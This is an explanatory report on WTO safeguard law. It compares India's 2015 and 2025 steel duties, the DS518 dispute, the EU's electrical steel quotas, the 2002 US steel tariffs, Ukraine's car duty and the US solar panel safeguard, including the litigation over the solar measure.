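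On 21 April 2025 India's Ministry of Finance issued *Notification No. 01/2025-Customs (SG)*, which imposed a 12 per cent duty for 200 days. Steel producers had asked for 25 per cent, SteelOrbis reported in *India's DGTR recommends temporary 12% safeguard duty on flat steel imports*. This time the duty covered cold-rolled, metal-coated and colour-coated products as well as hot-rolled steel. The investigators had found a "recent, sudden, sharp, and significant increase in imports" and concluded that delay would cause damage difficult to repair. The notification repeats these conclusions but does not give the evidence for them.

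The ministry exempted steel above certain prices. Hot-rolled coil, for example, was exempt from the safeguard duty if its price, including insurance and freight, was at least $675 a tonne. This gave some exporters a reason to charge more. Leaving ordinary customs duty aside, a buyer of coil priced at $650 would pay $728 with the 12 per cent duty. If the exporter raised the price to $675, the buyer would save $53, the exporter would earn $25 more and the Indian treasury would lose $78 in duty. The buyer and exporter could both gain in this way at any original price between about $603 and $675, so part of the benefit of the restriction could go to foreign producers, as it had with Japan's voluntary limits on car exports.

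The investigators issued their final findings on 16 August 2025, with 82 days of the provisional duty left, and recommended a three-year measure. The provisional duty expired after 6 November, but the ministry did not act on the recommendation until 30 December. The gap therefore came from the government's delay in deciding.

The ministry counted the three years of its definitive measure, *Notification No. 02/2025-Customs (SG)* (2025), from 21 April 2025 but charged no duty for the 53-day gap. It could have made up for the lost days by setting a later end date within the four-year limit. After the gap, the 12 per cent rate applied for only another 112 days before the first annual cut.

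The list of exempt countries also changed. The provisional duty had covered only two developing countries, China and Vietnam. The definitive duty exempted Vietnam for some products and covered Nepal for cold-rolled, metal-coated and colour-coated steel. Nepal's iron and steel exports had fallen by two-thirds by July 2026, according to *Indian safeguard duty slashes Nepal's iron and steel exports by two-thirds* (Prasain, 2026). Prasain also blamed Indian certification requirements, so the duty may account for only part of the fall.

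| | 2015 duty | 2025 duty |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation opened | 7 September 2015 | 19 December 2024 |
| Preliminary findings | 9 September 2015 | 18 March 2025 |
| Provisional duty began | 14 September 2015, at 20% | 21 April 2025, at 12% |
| 200th day | 31 March 2016 | 6 November 2025 |
| Final findings | 15 March 2016 | 16 August 2025 |
| Definitive duty imposed | 29 March 2016 | 30 December 2025 |
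| Days from provisional to definitive duty | 197 | 253 |
| Gap without duty | None | 53 days |
| Definitive period counted from | 14 September 2015 | 21 April 2025 |
| Rates over time | 20%, 18%, 15%, 10% | 12%, 11.5%, 11% |
| End date | 13 March 2018 | 20 April 2028 |

Neither measure exceeds three years, so neither required a mid-term review, and both fit within the three-year delay on retaliation.

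### Whether half-point cuts count as liberalization

India halved the earlier duty before ending it, from $100 to $50 on a tonne of steel priced at $500. The current duty on the same tonne falls from $60 to $57.50 and then to $55. That $5 cut over two years is small compared with ordinary movements in steel prices, such as the 22 per cent fall in import prices before the 2015 duty.

The treaty sets no minimum step, so India can reasonably say it has complied with the wording. Its current duty is also lighter overall, averaging 11.5 per cent over three years, ignoring the gap, compared with 16.6 per cent for the earlier measure. An exporter would probably prefer a nearly flat 12 per cent to a duty that started at 20 per cent.

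But progressive liberalization should also help producers adjust to competition before the protection ends, and the small cuts do little to help them. In April 2028 the duty will fall from 11 per cent to zero in one day, slightly more than the drop from 10 per cent in 2018. The ministry could also have loosened the measure by lowering the exemption prices, but it kept all five the same as under the provisional duty.

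Indian officials' public statements don't suggest that the industry will soon need less protection. *Goyal urges Japanese firms to buy steel from India* (Rai, 2026) reports that commerce minister Piyush Goyal defended the duty to Japanese companies in August 2026, saying that India had room to double its steel capacity and that people investing in it "want protection". New plants could make the industry more competitive, which would count as adjustment, but they could also leave it with more capacity to protect in 2028. JSW Steel, a large producer, was among the applicants in 2015 and again in 2024, after the earlier safeguard had ended.

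### Japan's challenge

Japan sold hot-rolled coil worth 56.84 billion yen, or $502 million, to India in 2014. Its sales fell sharply after the 2015 duty, according to *WTO upholds Japan's complaint over India's safeguard on steel imports*, an agency story in Zee Business. Japan began the dispute, DS518, by requesting consultations on 20 December 2016. A three-person panel heard the case, and the WTO circulated the panel's report on 6 November 2018.

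The panel found fault with most of India's reasoning. India had not shown that the surge in imports resulted from unforeseen developments and from its trade obligations. India's findings on the increase in imports, serious injury and the threat of injury were also inadequate. India had also not established that imports caused the harm, or properly separated their effects from those of other causes.

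Because of these failures, India also breached ordinary trade commitments that a lawful safeguard would have excused it from. It had charged an extra duty missing from its list of concessions, and had favoured some countries by exempting them. The panel also found that India had described the product and the proposed measure too imprecisely, and had given Japan too little opportunity to consult beforehand.

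Only one of the breaches was specific to the provisional stage. India notified the Committee on Safeguards two weeks after imposing the provisional duty, instead of beforehand. It argued that the injury was urgent and that a mere procedural requirement should not weaken its right to act. Japan replied that all provisional measures are urgent, so urgency could not excuse late notice. The panel agreed with Japan that India was not exempt.

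Japan did not bring a claim under Article 6, so the panel did not decide whether the circumstances in September 2015 had been critical. It also declined to rule on Japan's claim that the duty was higher and lasted longer than necessary, because it had already found the measure unlawful on other grounds. The panel did accept India's definition of the domestic industry, as well as India's delays of six to eight days in notifying the opening of the investigation, the final findings and the definitive duty.

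### Ruling on a duty that had expired

India's duty ended on 13 March 2018, almost eight months before the WTO published the panel's report. India told the panel that a ruling would serve no useful purpose. It said that it did not intend to extend the measure and that the waiting period prevented it from quickly imposing another. Japan answered that safeguards are temporary by nature, and that if panels refused to judge them after they expired, governments could impose unlawful ones and let them run out before anyone could challenge them effectively.

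The panel decided to rule because the duty had been in force when the WTO established the panel in April 2017, Japan still wanted a decision, and the two governments still disagreed about whether India had acted lawfully. The duty might also still have some effect, because Indian customs could claim unpaid duty on past imports for two years after clearing the goods, or for five if the importer had colluded or deliberately misstated facts. The panel therefore recommended that India comply "to the extent that the measure continues to have any effects". It did not recommend that India refund duties already collected.

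India appealed on 14 December 2018 (WTO, *Notification of an Appeal by India*, 2018), and Japan cross-appealed a week later. One disputed point was the recommendation. The Office of the United States Trade Representative supported Japan in its *Third Participant Submission of the United States of America* (2019), arguing that a panel must judge a measure as it stood when the WTO established the panel, and must always make a recommendation if it finds a breach. Otherwise a government could withdraw a measure during the case and reimpose it later, and the complaining country would have to start over.

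The Appellate Body never settled the point. On 12 February 2019 it told members that it had a backlog and only three judges left, and would not be able to staff the case for some time, according to antidumping.vn's *Dispute Settlement DS518* (2016). By December it could hear no appeals. Members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal against it is pending, so India faces no binding ruling. USTR's web page *India* lists the dispute as pending.

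Besides the broken appeal system, delay was an obstacle. Japan requested consultations fifteen months after the provisional duty began, and the report came more than 22 months after that. If Japan had requested consultations on 29 March 2016, the day India imposed the definitive duty, and the case had moved at the same pace, the report would have appeared in mid-February 2018. That was about four weeks before the duty expired, and India could still have appealed.

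### What took over from the safeguard in 2018

When the safeguard ended in March 2018, India already had anti-dumping duties on hot-rolled flat steel from six countries, including China and Japan. It had introduced them in August 2016, and they stayed in force afterwards. The ministry subtracted any anti-dumping duty from the safeguard duty, so importers did not pay both in full. If an importer's anti-dumping duty was 12 per cent of the price in early 2018, for example, it already cancelled the 10 per cent safeguard duty, so the importer paid the same after the safeguard ended.

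India may soon repeat the sequence. Business Today's *India to monitor steel imports for two months before deciding on fresh curbs* (2026) reported that India was a net importer of finished steel in May 2026 for the second month in a row, despite the safeguard. On 26 June, Argus Media's *India starts AD probe into hot-rolled steel imports* (2026) reported a new anti-dumping investigation into steel from China, Japan and Russia. Any resulting duties could continue after the safeguard expires in April 2028.

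### The EU's provisional quotas on electrical steel

The European Union used a different form of provisional measure on 18 September 2026. It restricted grain-oriented electrical steel, which manufacturers use in the cores of power transformers. European Commission's *Commission imposes provisional safeguard measures on imports of grain-oriented electrical steel* (2026) describes tariff-rate quotas combined with price thresholds. The Commission had opened its investigation in March and concluded that the industry urgently needed protection from imports, global overcapacity and the closure of traditional export markets. (This measure is separate from the EU's general steel safeguard.)

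A tariff-rate quota only partly fits Article 6's preference for a refundable tariff. Customs can refund the higher duty on imports beyond the quota, but an exporter who stops shipping when the quota is full has no duty to recover. An ordinary tariff has a milder version of the same problem. If India had refunded its 2015 duty, the money would have gone to the importers who paid it and would not have compensated the Japanese mills that lost orders.

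The EU measure also covers parts made from the steel, including cores already installed in imported transformers. The Commission called this a novelty. Covering these parts makes it harder to avoid the restriction by importing the steel inside a finished product, and also protects European transformer makers. But it extends an emergency restriction to a more complex product before the investigation is complete.

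EU investigations normally take up to nine months, or up to eleven in exceptional circumstances. In this case the eleven-month limit falls in late February 2027, more than a month before the 200 days run out. A gap like India's would therefore be likely only if member states were slow to approve a definitive measure.

### Whether the provisional decision settles the final one

The argument for acting early is strongest when the harm would happen during the investigation. At the rate the Director General estimated in 2015, another 1.8 million tonnes of hot-rolled coil would have entered India in the 197 days before the definitive decision. Indian producers could not have recovered the sales they lost to those imports, but the government could have refunded the duty to importers if the final findings had not supported it.

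The 2025 case makes the claim of urgency less convincing. India had found that any delay would cause damage difficult to repair, but then let the duty lapse for 53 days despite already having a recommendation to continue it. The provisional duty may have eased the pressure enough for the government to wait, or the circumstances may have been less critical than it claimed.

In both cases the definitive duty began at the same rate as the provisional one and counted from the same date. This could be because the early decision had settled the later one, or because the early evidence was sound. The DS518 ruling points towards the first explanation for the 2015 duty, because the government kept the 20 per cent rate even though six more months of investigation had not produced adequate findings on imports, injury or causation.

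Refunds protect importers, but they may also discourage a government from lowering a duty it set too high. Under Indian rules, the government had to return the difference if the final duty was lower than the provisional one. Cutting the rate from 20 to 15 per cent in March 2016 would have meant repaying a quarter of the duty collected since September.

The 200-day limit puts some pressure on the government to decide again. When India missed it in 2025, the duty stopped, and the Ministry of Finance had to issue a new measure to bring it back. In the EU, a definitive measure on electrical steel needs the votes of at least 15 member states representing 65 per cent of the EU's population, so the Commission cannot make its provisional decision final on its own. In India, the same ministry imposed both the provisional and the definitive duties.

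## US steel and Ukrainian cars: safeguards withdrawn early after WTO disputes

The United States and Ukraine each withdrew a planned three-year safeguard early after losing a WTO dispute. The American steel tariffs lasted about 20 months, from March 2002 to December 2003. Ukraine's duty on cars lasted about 29 months, from April 2013 to September 2015.

Both disputes took roughly 20 months to reach a decisive ruling. But the EU complained about the steel tariffs before they took effect and had counter-tariffs ready when the ruling came. Japan complained about the car duty only after it had been in force for six months, and the duty was close to expiring by the time Ukraine complied.

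### The steel tariffs of 2002

President George W. Bush announced the steel tariffs on 5 March 2002, after the US International Trade Commission (ITC) had found that imports were injuring much of the industry. The tariffs took effect on 20 March and covered ten groups of products. On flat-rolled steel, the largest group, the extra tariff started at 30 per cent and was to fall to 24 per cent after one year and 18 per cent after two. Tariffs on the other groups started at 8 to 30 per cent. Bush exempted many developing countries, as well as Canada, Mexico, Israel and Jordan, which had free-trade agreements with the United States.

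The US steel safeguard was planned to last three years and one day. The extra day made a mid-term review compulsory, and the ITC delivered its review report in September 2003.

The EU requested consultations on 7 March 2002, two days after the announcement. Japan, South Korea, China, Switzerland, Norway, New Zealand and Brazil filed their own complaints, and a single panel heard all eight. It ruled against all ten groups of tariffs in July 2003. The United States appealed in August, and the Appellate Body ruled on 10 November.

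### Why the Appellate Body ruled against the United States

The ITC named four events to meet the unforeseen-developments condition: the Asian financial crisis, the economic crisis in Russia, the strength of the American market and the rising dollar. According to Zhou and Fang (2023), in *‘Unforeseen Developments’ Before and After US*, the United States argued that the Asian crisis had cut steel consumption in five economies and weakened their currencies. It also argued that large amounts of steel from the former Soviet Union had reached world markets after the breakup, and that the strong American economy and dollar had then drawn the surplus to the United States.

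The panel accepted that American negotiators could not have foreseen the two crises when they concluded the Uruguay Round. This was the first time a WTO panel had found that unforeseen developments existed. It held that the strong market and dollar counted as unforeseen developments only in combination with the crises.

The United States lost on the next step because it had explained why steel imports in general might rise but had imposed tariffs on specific products. The Appellate Body agreed with the panel that the ITC should have used the data in its own report to show how these events had increased imports of each product. A weak Korean currency, for example, might explain a surge in flat steel without explaining one in stainless wire. All ten groups of tariffs failed this test.

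The Appellate Body also found that the ITC had not properly explained its finding of increased imports for flat steel, hot-rolled bar and stainless steel rod. Imports of flat steel had peaked in 1998 and were falling steeply in the first half of 2001, shortly before the ITC made its finding. A recent drop in imports did not rule out a safeguard under the treaty, but the ITC had to explain why the drop did not undermine its conclusion.

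The exemptions caused a further breach. The ITC had counted imports from Canada, Mexico and the other exempt partners when it assessed the injury, but the tariffs did not apply to them. The Appellate Body held that a government that exempts some suppliers must show that imports from the remaining ones meet the conditions for a safeguard by themselves.

The panel had also faulted the ITC's analysis of causation. The Appellate Body did not decide most of that issue, because it had already found against the tariffs on other grounds.

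### The EU's two retaliation lists

Article 8.3 normally delays retaliation for three years, but only if the safeguard responds to an absolute increase in imports and conforms to the treaty. The EU planned separately for each condition. In June 2002 it adopted a regulation with two lists of American goods.

The EU planned to impose 100 per cent duties on the goods in the shorter list, which were worth roughly €380 million a year. It argued that this part of its retaliation need not wait because imports of some steel products had not risen in absolute terms. The duties could therefore begin on 18 June 2002, 90 days after the steel tariffs took effect.

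The longer list was for the products whose imports had risen. The EU would apply it on 20 March 2005, when the three-year delay ended, or five days after WTO members adopted a ruling against the United States, if that came sooner. Together, the two lists covered about $2.2 billion of American exports, including fruit juice and clothing.

The EU compromised on the unsettled question of who decides whether a safeguard conforms to the treaty. It judged for itself whether imports had risen, which is largely a matter of statistics, but waited for the WTO to judge whether the tariffs were lawful. The United States could have disputed the EU's reading of the statistics, but no panel had to settle that question because the EU held back the shorter list in 2002, after the United States exempted hundreds of steel products from the tariffs.

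European duties on the longer list became a more immediate threat in November 2003, when the Appellate Body ruled against the US steel tariffs. WTO members were due to adopt the ruling on 10 December, so the duties could begin on 15 December. Bush withdrew the tariffs on 4 December, 24 days after the ruling.

Bush said that the tariffs had achieved their purpose and that economic circumstances had changed, which may have been part of why he withdrew them. American companies that bought steel had complained about higher prices, and the ITC's review had given him an occasion to reconsider. But the EU's timetable more easily explains why he withdrew them when he did.

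Under ordinary WTO procedure, the EU would have had to wait much longer. A government that loses a dispute usually gets a reasonable period to comply, with a guideline maximum of 15 months, and the winner may seek permission to retaliate only after that. Fifteen months from 10 December 2003 would have been 10 March 2005, ten days before the tariffs' three-year term ended, so the United States could have kept them for almost the full term without facing retaliation. Under Article 8, the EU could act within days because retaliation counts as a way to restore the balance of concessions.

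### Ukraine's car duty

Ukraine joined the WTO in May 2008 and cut its tariff on cars from 25 to 10 per cent. The financial crisis followed within months. According to *Does Safeguards Need Saving?* (Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Lester, 2017), Ukrainians bought about half their cars on credit in 2008 but about 5 per cent in 2009, when demand for new cars fell by 74 per cent. Volkswagen, Opel and Audi stopped making cars in the country.

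The remaining Ukrainian factories mostly assembled foreign brands under licence, and their owners hoped a safeguard would bring foreign carmakers back. They had some reason for this hope, because the Russian company AvtoVAZ had expanded its assembly in Ukraine after the country restricted Russian cars in 2002.

Ukraine opened an investigation into car imports in mid-2011 and examined data from 2008 to 2010. On 28 April 2012 it found a threat of serious injury and decided on a three-year duty, but it did not publish the decision until 14 March 2013. Importers began paying in April 2013. Accounts of the case give different starting dates because they count from different steps in this process. Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Lester suggest that competing lobbying by carmakers and importers could explain the delay.

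The duty on cars with engines of 1.5 to 2.2 litres started at 12.95 per cent and was to fall to 8.63 per cent after 12 months and 4.32 per cent after 24. For engines of 1 to 1.5 litres, the rates were 6.46, 4.31 and 2.15 per cent. On a €15,000 car in the larger engine range, the duty would be about €1,943 in the first year, €1,295 in the second and €648 in the third. These cuts were much larger than those in India's current steel duty.

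### An increase while imports fell by 71 per cent

Between 2008 and 2010 the number of cars imported into Ukraine fell by 71 per cent. The authorities still found an increase relative to domestic production, which had fallen even further. Makhinova, Brovko and Mykuliak (2016), lawyers at a Ukrainian firm, put the drop in production at 78.9 per cent in *Ukraine*, their review of the case. If imports and production both start at 100, imports end at 29 and production at about 21, so the ratio of imports to production rises by about 38 per cent, the increase on which Ukraine relied.

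The treaty allows a safeguard based on a relative increase like this one, and Japan did not dispute the arithmetic. But the panel, following earlier rulings, held that the increase must also be recent, sudden, sharp and significant. A higher ratio at the end of the period than at the beginning was not enough.

Ukraine's published notice compared 2008 with 2010 and left out 2009. A government could make almost any series appear to rise this way by choosing a low starting year. The omission mattered here because, as Japan pointed out in its arguments annexed to the panel report in WTO's *Ukraine* (2015), imports fell by 8.9 per cent relative to production between 2008 and 2009, and then rose in 2010.

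Those figures imply a rise of about half in 2010 alone, which Ukraine might have presented as sudden and sharp, but it did not argue this in its notice. Ukraine told the panel that it had done a more detailed analysis, which was confidential. The panel replied that Ukraine had not explained how an analysis of trends, as opposed to the import volumes themselves, could be confidential. According to Mayer Brown's *WTO Panel Rules Against Ukraine On Numerous Issues Regarding Its Safeguard Measure* (2015), the panel also examined the evidence itself and did not find the increase sudden, sharp or significant enough.

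### How old the evidence may be

The recency test comes from the treaty's wording. A government may apply a safeguard if a product "is being imported" in increased quantities, and the panel read the present tense as requiring recent evidence. The data ended in December 2010, 16 months before the authorities made their finding in April 2012, and the panel accepted that gap. By March 2013, when in the panel's view Ukraine decided to apply the duty, the data were more than two years old. The panel held that Ukraine could no longer rely on them alone to show that imports were increasing.

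The panel did not set a maximum age for the evidence, and said the acceptable gap would depend on the case. According to Mayer Brown, the panel wanted to keep governments from taking emergency action when there was no emergency. The test therefore puts some limit on how long a government may wait before it acts. A government that waits a year to act on a finding may have to investigate again.

The delay also weakened Ukraine's finding of threatened injury. If injury was "clearly imminent" in April 2012, as the treaty requires, it should have been visible by March 2013, but the authorities had examined no data for the intervening period. The figures Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Lester collected show domestic production rising from 54,000 cars in 2010 to 68,000 in 2011. The industry was still weak, with output far below the 327,000 cars of 2008, but it does not appear to have been about to decline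 further.

The panel found that Ukraine had made no proper forecast. Ukraine did not state in its notice how imports, foreign producers' export capacity or the domestic industry's condition were likely to develop. It also left unclear whether it had found actual injury or a threat of injury, and only confirmed that it meant a threat when the panel asked.

### Unforeseen developments: where Ukraine's argument was circular

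Ukraine did worse than the United States on the unforeseen-developments test. Its authorities named the relative increase in imports as the unforeseen development. But unforeseen developments are supposed to cause the increase, so the explanation in the notice was in effect circular.

During the dispute, Ukraine argued that the unforeseen development was the global economic crisis. This was plausible, since few negotiators in early 2008 expected demand for cars to fall by three-quarters. The panel disregarded the argument because it was not in the published notice. Ukraine also lost on the related requirement to show the effect of its own trade obligations. It had cut its car tariff by more than half on joining the WTO, and Japan did not dispute this commitment, but the notice did not mention it.

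Even if Ukraine had cited the crisis in time, it would have had to explain why a fall in demand hurt domestic producers more than importers. Japan argued that the fall in demand itself would then have caused any injury. Citing the crisis could have helped Ukraine meet this test but made it harder to show that imports caused the injury.

### How the panel tested causation

A panel first checks whether imports rose at the same time as the industry's condition worsened. The panel in the American steel case held that the two should normally coincide, and the panel in the Ukrainian case adopted the same approach. If they don't coincide, the government has to explain why, though coincidence does not prove that imports caused the injury.

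In Ukraine, the timing did not seem to fit the claim that imports had harmed the car industry. Between 2008 and 2009 the industry's condition worsened while imports fell, even relative to production. Between 2009 and 2010 imports rose relative to production while some measures of the industry's condition improved. The panel said that Ukraine should have explained why a causal link existed despite these movements, but did not say that they ruled one out.

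Ukraine also had to separate the effect of imports from that of other causes. In a document sent to exporting countries, it mentioned the economic crisis, the industry's lack of competitiveness and the removal of a temporary 13 per cent import surcharge in 2009. It asserted that the injury from these factors could not be attributed to imports, but did not estimate how much harm each had done or explain how its authorities had separated these effects. The treaty lets a government choose its own method for doing this, but requires it to use one and explain it.

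The panel did not do its own investigation of the industry, but Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Lester did the calculation that Ukraine had left out. They used a simple supply-and-demand model to estimate how much of the fall in car production came from changes in demand, domestic supply and foreign supply. If cheap imports had driven domestic producers out of the market, the price of cars should have fallen and people should have bought more of them. Instead, the average price rose from €13,965 in 2008 to €16,605 in 2010, and sales fell from 623,000 cars to about 163,000.

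In the main example, production fell by about 84 per cent. The fall in demand accounted for 50 percentage points and the fall in domestic supply for 99, while the change in imports offset 65. The exact shares depend on assumptions about how strongly buyers and producers respond to prices, but imports were not a cause of the injury under any of the assumptions tested.

The paper acknowledges a weakness in this result. Domestic supply fell partly because foreign carmakers stopped assembling cars in Ukraine, and the lower tariff may have led them to export finished cars there instead. If so, the tariff cut did injure the industry, but the injury appears in the model as a fall in domestic supply. Ukraine might have made a better case by blaming the tariff concession, although it would still have had to show that it could not have foreseen the effect.

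### Loosening the duty and consulting exporters

Japan had less success with its claims about the time rules. It argued that Ukraine had breached Article 7.4, on progressive liberalization, by not announcing a timetable before applying the duty. The panel disagreed, holding that Article 7.4 requires a government to loosen a measure at regular intervals but does not specify their length, and it considered 12 months reasonable. The panel made no finding against Ukraine under Article 7.1, which limits a measure to the time necessary. According to Mayer Brown, the panel rejected some of Japan's other claims about the application, duration and liberalization of the duty and left others undecided.

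Ukraine did breach Article 8.1, on maintaining a balance of concessions. The panel reasoned that exporters could not work out an equivalent concession unless they knew how quickly the duty would fall. The rule on loosening did not require Ukraine to publish a timetable, but Ukraine should have given exporters a proposed one to discuss in the consultations.

Ukraine was also late with several notices. It took 11 days to tell the Committee on Safeguards that it had opened the investigation, which the panel considered too long, and almost 11 months to report its finding of threatened injury.

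Panels normally tell the losing government to bring its measure into line with the rules and let it decide how. This panel suggested that Ukraine revoke the duty entirely, because of the nature and number of the breaches. Ukraine did not appeal. In *Ukraine Promises to Lift Auto Safeguard Duties*, a July article for a car-industry news site, Nuthall (2015) reported that the government had promised to lift the duty while complaining about the ruling. The duty ended on 30 September 2015.

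### Whether a government can impose a lawful safeguard

By 2016 WTO panels had ruled on ten safeguards under the Agreement on Safeguards and found a violation in every case. Critics concluded that the rules were impossible to meet. Alan Sykes, an American law professor, had already argued in a 2003 article, *The Safeguards Mess*, that the case law made it nearly impossible to use safeguards lawfully, because the Appellate Body kept faulting governments' reasoning without giving them a coherent standard to follow.

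Sykes also thought that the causation test made little economic sense. As Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Lester summarize his argument, the original GATT rule treated a tariff concession as the cause of increased imports, which then injured an industry. Later rulings treated the imports themselves as the initial cause. But imports rise because of other things, such as a tariff cut, a cheaper foreign currency or a domestic strike, and the harm done by imports may not be separable from the harm done by those causes.

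Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Lester replied that the ten cases were a poor sample. Governments had imposed 147 safeguards between January 1995 and April 2015, and trading partners had challenged only 26 of them and obtained rulings on ten. Governments tend to bring cases they expect to win, and more than 90 per cent of all WTO claims end in a finding of violation. Complainants had also won all nine rulings on food-safety and plant- and animal-health measures, yet few people said the rules on such measures did not work. The United States had successfully defended a restriction on Chinese tyres, although it had acted under special rules that China accepted when it joined the WTO.

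The reply explains why ten losses out of ten do not prove that every safeguard is unlawful, but Sykes made a somewhat different charge. The 137 safeguards that escaped a ruling may have done so because they were lawful, because exporters lost too little to bother, or because a case would have taken too long. The comparison with other WTO cases is also limited, because a rule can be too strict even if governments often lose under other rules. The tyre case is weak evidence about whether anyone could satisfy the ordinary safeguard rules.

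The reasons governments lost are better evidence. Zhou and Fang found that most governments that failed the unforeseen-developments test had ignored it or dealt with it in a few lines. In two early cases, the American authorities did not address it because American law did not then require it. Argentina, like Ukraine, treated the import surge itself as the unforeseen event. Only the United States in the steel case and India in its later case gave detailed explanations, and Zhou and Fang thought more data could have filled the gaps in both.

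The test therefore looks demanding but possible to meet, at least for a government with experienced investigators. In 2021 a WTO panel upheld an American safeguard on solar panels, a ruling Zhou and Fang considered far too lenient. A later panel returned to the stricter approach and ruled against the EU's steel safeguard.

Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Lester proposed two reforms. Panels could accept imperfect reasoning more readily, which would not require changing the treaty. More radically, an international tribunal could decide from the start whether a safeguard was justified. This would remove the bias of a government judging its own industry's case, and would avoid a national investigation followed by a WTO dispute, which together took four years in Ukraine. But the tribunal would need to work quickly enough for emergencies, and many governments would probably not want to ask it for permission.

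### What a ruling can still change after 20 months

| | US steel | Ukrainian cars |
|---|---|---|
| Planned length | Three years and one day | Three years |
| Duty began | 20 March 2002 | April 2013 |
| First request for consultations | 7 March 2002 | 30 October 2013 |
| Panel report | 11 July 2003 | 26 June 2015 |
| Appellate Body report | 10 November 2003 | No appeal |
| Withdrawal | 4 December 2003 | 30 September 2015 |
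| Request to decisive ruling | 20 months | 20 months |
| Share of planned time in force | 57% | 82% |

These percentages understate how much of the planned protection each government obtained, because the duties were highest at the start. Multiplying each rate by the time it was meant to apply gives a rough measure of the planned protection. The US duties on flat steel were planned at 30, 24 and 18 per cent for a year each, and withdrawal cancelled about 35 per cent of that total. For Ukrainian duties on cars with larger engines, withdrawal cancelled only about 9 per cent. Mondaq's *Safeguard duties on imports of passenger cars to Ukraine will be revoked* noted that the Ukrainian duties had already fallen to 4.32 and 2.15 per cent by the time of the ruling.

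Progressive liberalization gives exporters relief each year, but it also means that an unlawful safeguard does most of its harm before a panel can rule on it. In Ukraine, the legal victory saved importers about €648 on a €15,000 car during the last six and a half months of the safeguard's planned term, which was less than the scheduled cuts had already saved.

Neither government had to repay the duties it had collected. WTO rulings generally require a government to change its future conduct and do not compensate for the past. The treaty has a refund rule for provisional duties but none for definitive duties that a panel later finds unlawful, even if the panel concludes that the investigation should never have led to a duty.

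Exporters can improve their position by acting early. The EU complained before the American tariffs began and notified its planned retaliation within the 90 days that Article 8 allows. Exporters facing Ukraine's duty were also exempt from the three-year delay on retaliation, because the duty was based on a relative increase in imports. But the 90 days ended in July 2013, and Japan did not request consultations until October. If Japan had requested them in April and the case had moved at the same pace, the panel would have ruled around December 2014, before the second cut in the duty.

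Both of these disputes took 20 months, so a government that imposed an 18-month safeguard could expect it to expire before a ruling, even if another country complained promptly. The time limit would still end the protection on schedule, but exporters would have little practical way to enforce the conditions for imposing the safeguard.

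## US solar panels, 2018–2026: what it takes to extend a safeguard

The American safeguard on solar panels lasted the full eight years the WTO treaty allows, from 7 February 2018 to 6 February 2026. Officials could extend it beyond the fourth year only if they found that the industry was adjusting to imports and still needed protection. They found both, although reported American production of solar cells had by then fallen to zero.

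A solar cell turns sunlight into electricity, and a panel, or module, is a set of connected cells. In May 2017, Suniva, a manufacturer that had just filed for bankruptcy, asked for protection from imported cells and panels, and another producer, SolarWorld, joined the request. The US International Trade Commission (ITC) found that imports had risen from 2.1 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity in 2012 to 12.8 GW in 2016.

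President Donald Trump imposed the safeguard through the Federal Register's *Proclamation 9693* (2018), alongside another on washing machines. Imported panels faced an extra tariff of 30 per cent in the first year, falling by five points a year to 15 per cent in the fourth. Under a tariff-rate quota, the first 2.5 GW of cells imported each year were exempt from the extra tariff, and any further cells faced the same rate as panels.

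| Year beginning 7 February | Extra tariff | Cells free of the tariff | Two-sided panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 30% | 2.5 GW | Covered |
| 2019 | 25% | 2.5 GW | Exempt from June |
| 2020 | 20% | 2.5 GW | Covered again from 25 October |
| 2021 | 18%, then 15% from 16 November | 2.5 GW | Exempt again from 16 November |
| 2022 | 14.75% | 5 GW | Exempt |
| 2023 | 14.5% | 5 GW | Exempt |
| 2024 | 14.25% | 12.5 GW from 1 August | Reportedly covered from June |
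| 2025 | 14% | 12.5 GW | Reportedly covered |

### A mid-term review that led to a tighter measure

The ITC delivered its mid-term report on 7 February 2020, two years after the tariffs began. It found that panel prices had kept falling but were higher than they would have been without the safeguard. Several companies had opened panel factories, while the main American cell makers had stopped production. According to PV Tech's *Trump solar tariffs failing to kickstart US upstream turnaround, review finds*, the Solar Energy Industries Association (SEIA), a trade body opposed to the tariffs, acknowledged the finding that they had brought investment but still wanted them phased out.

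By then the government was in court over two-sided panels, which generate electricity from light on both faces. The US Trade Representative had exempted them in June 2019, then tried to withdraw the exemption in October 2019 and again in April 2020. The US Court of International Trade blocked both attempts. In March 2020 the ITC advised that two-sided panels cost almost the same to make as ordinary ones and could replace them in every part of the market. Exempt imports would therefore push down the price of American panels.

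Trump acted on this advice in October 2020. *Proclamation 10101* (Federal Register, 2020) ended the exemption and raised the fourth-year tariff from 15 to 18 per cent. He said the exemption had weakened the safeguard and that the higher rate would restore its intended effect. Representatives of most of the domestic industry had petitioned for the changes.

### Whether the President could tighten the safeguard

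Importers sued, and the main dispute was over the word "modify". American law allows the President to "reduce, modify, or terminate" a safeguard after the mid-term report if most of the industry asks and it has made a positive adjustment. On 16 November 2021 Judge Gary Katzmann of the trade court ruled that "modify" covered only changes that made trade freer. He saw the clause as a way to loosen or end protection once an industry had adapted, and did not think Congress had meant it to allow new restrictions at that point. His ruling restored the exemption and the 15 per cent rate less than three months before the first period ended.

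An appeals court reversed this decision two years later, in *Solar Energy Industries Association v. United States*. Courts have only limited power to review a President's decisions on foreign trade, so the importers had to show that Trump had clearly misread the law. Judge Stark (2023) therefore did not decide which reading of the law was better.

Stark concluded that they had not. "Modify" can mean a change in either direction, and Congress had deleted the words "but not increase" from an earlier version of the clause. President Bill Clinton also appeared to have used the clause to tighten a safeguard on wheat gluten in 2000.

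The importers also pointed out that if an industry has not tried hard enough to adjust, the President may only reduce or end its protection. They thought it absurd that an industry could get more protection because it had adjusted. Stark accepted the government's answer that Congress may have wanted to give the President more flexibility to protect progress already under way. This interpretation gives an industry a reason to invest during the first half of a safeguard, but it also lets a successful industry ask for more protection than the government originally announced.

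The appeals court did limit modifications. They must be fairly small, and American law, like the WTO treaty, requires duties to come down at regular intervals. In one passage Stark concluded that a modified tariff therefore could not exceed the previous year's, 20 per cent in this case. In another he put the ceiling at the highest rate in the original measure, 30 per cent. Trump's 18 per cent was within both limits, but a future President could raise a tariff much further under the second.

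The WTO treaty gives less support for tightening a safeguard midway. Article 7.4 provides for withdrawing a measure or loosening it faster after a mid-term review, but does not mention tightening it. The new tariff rate is fairly easy to defend, because rates of 30, 25, 20 and 18 per cent still fall every year.

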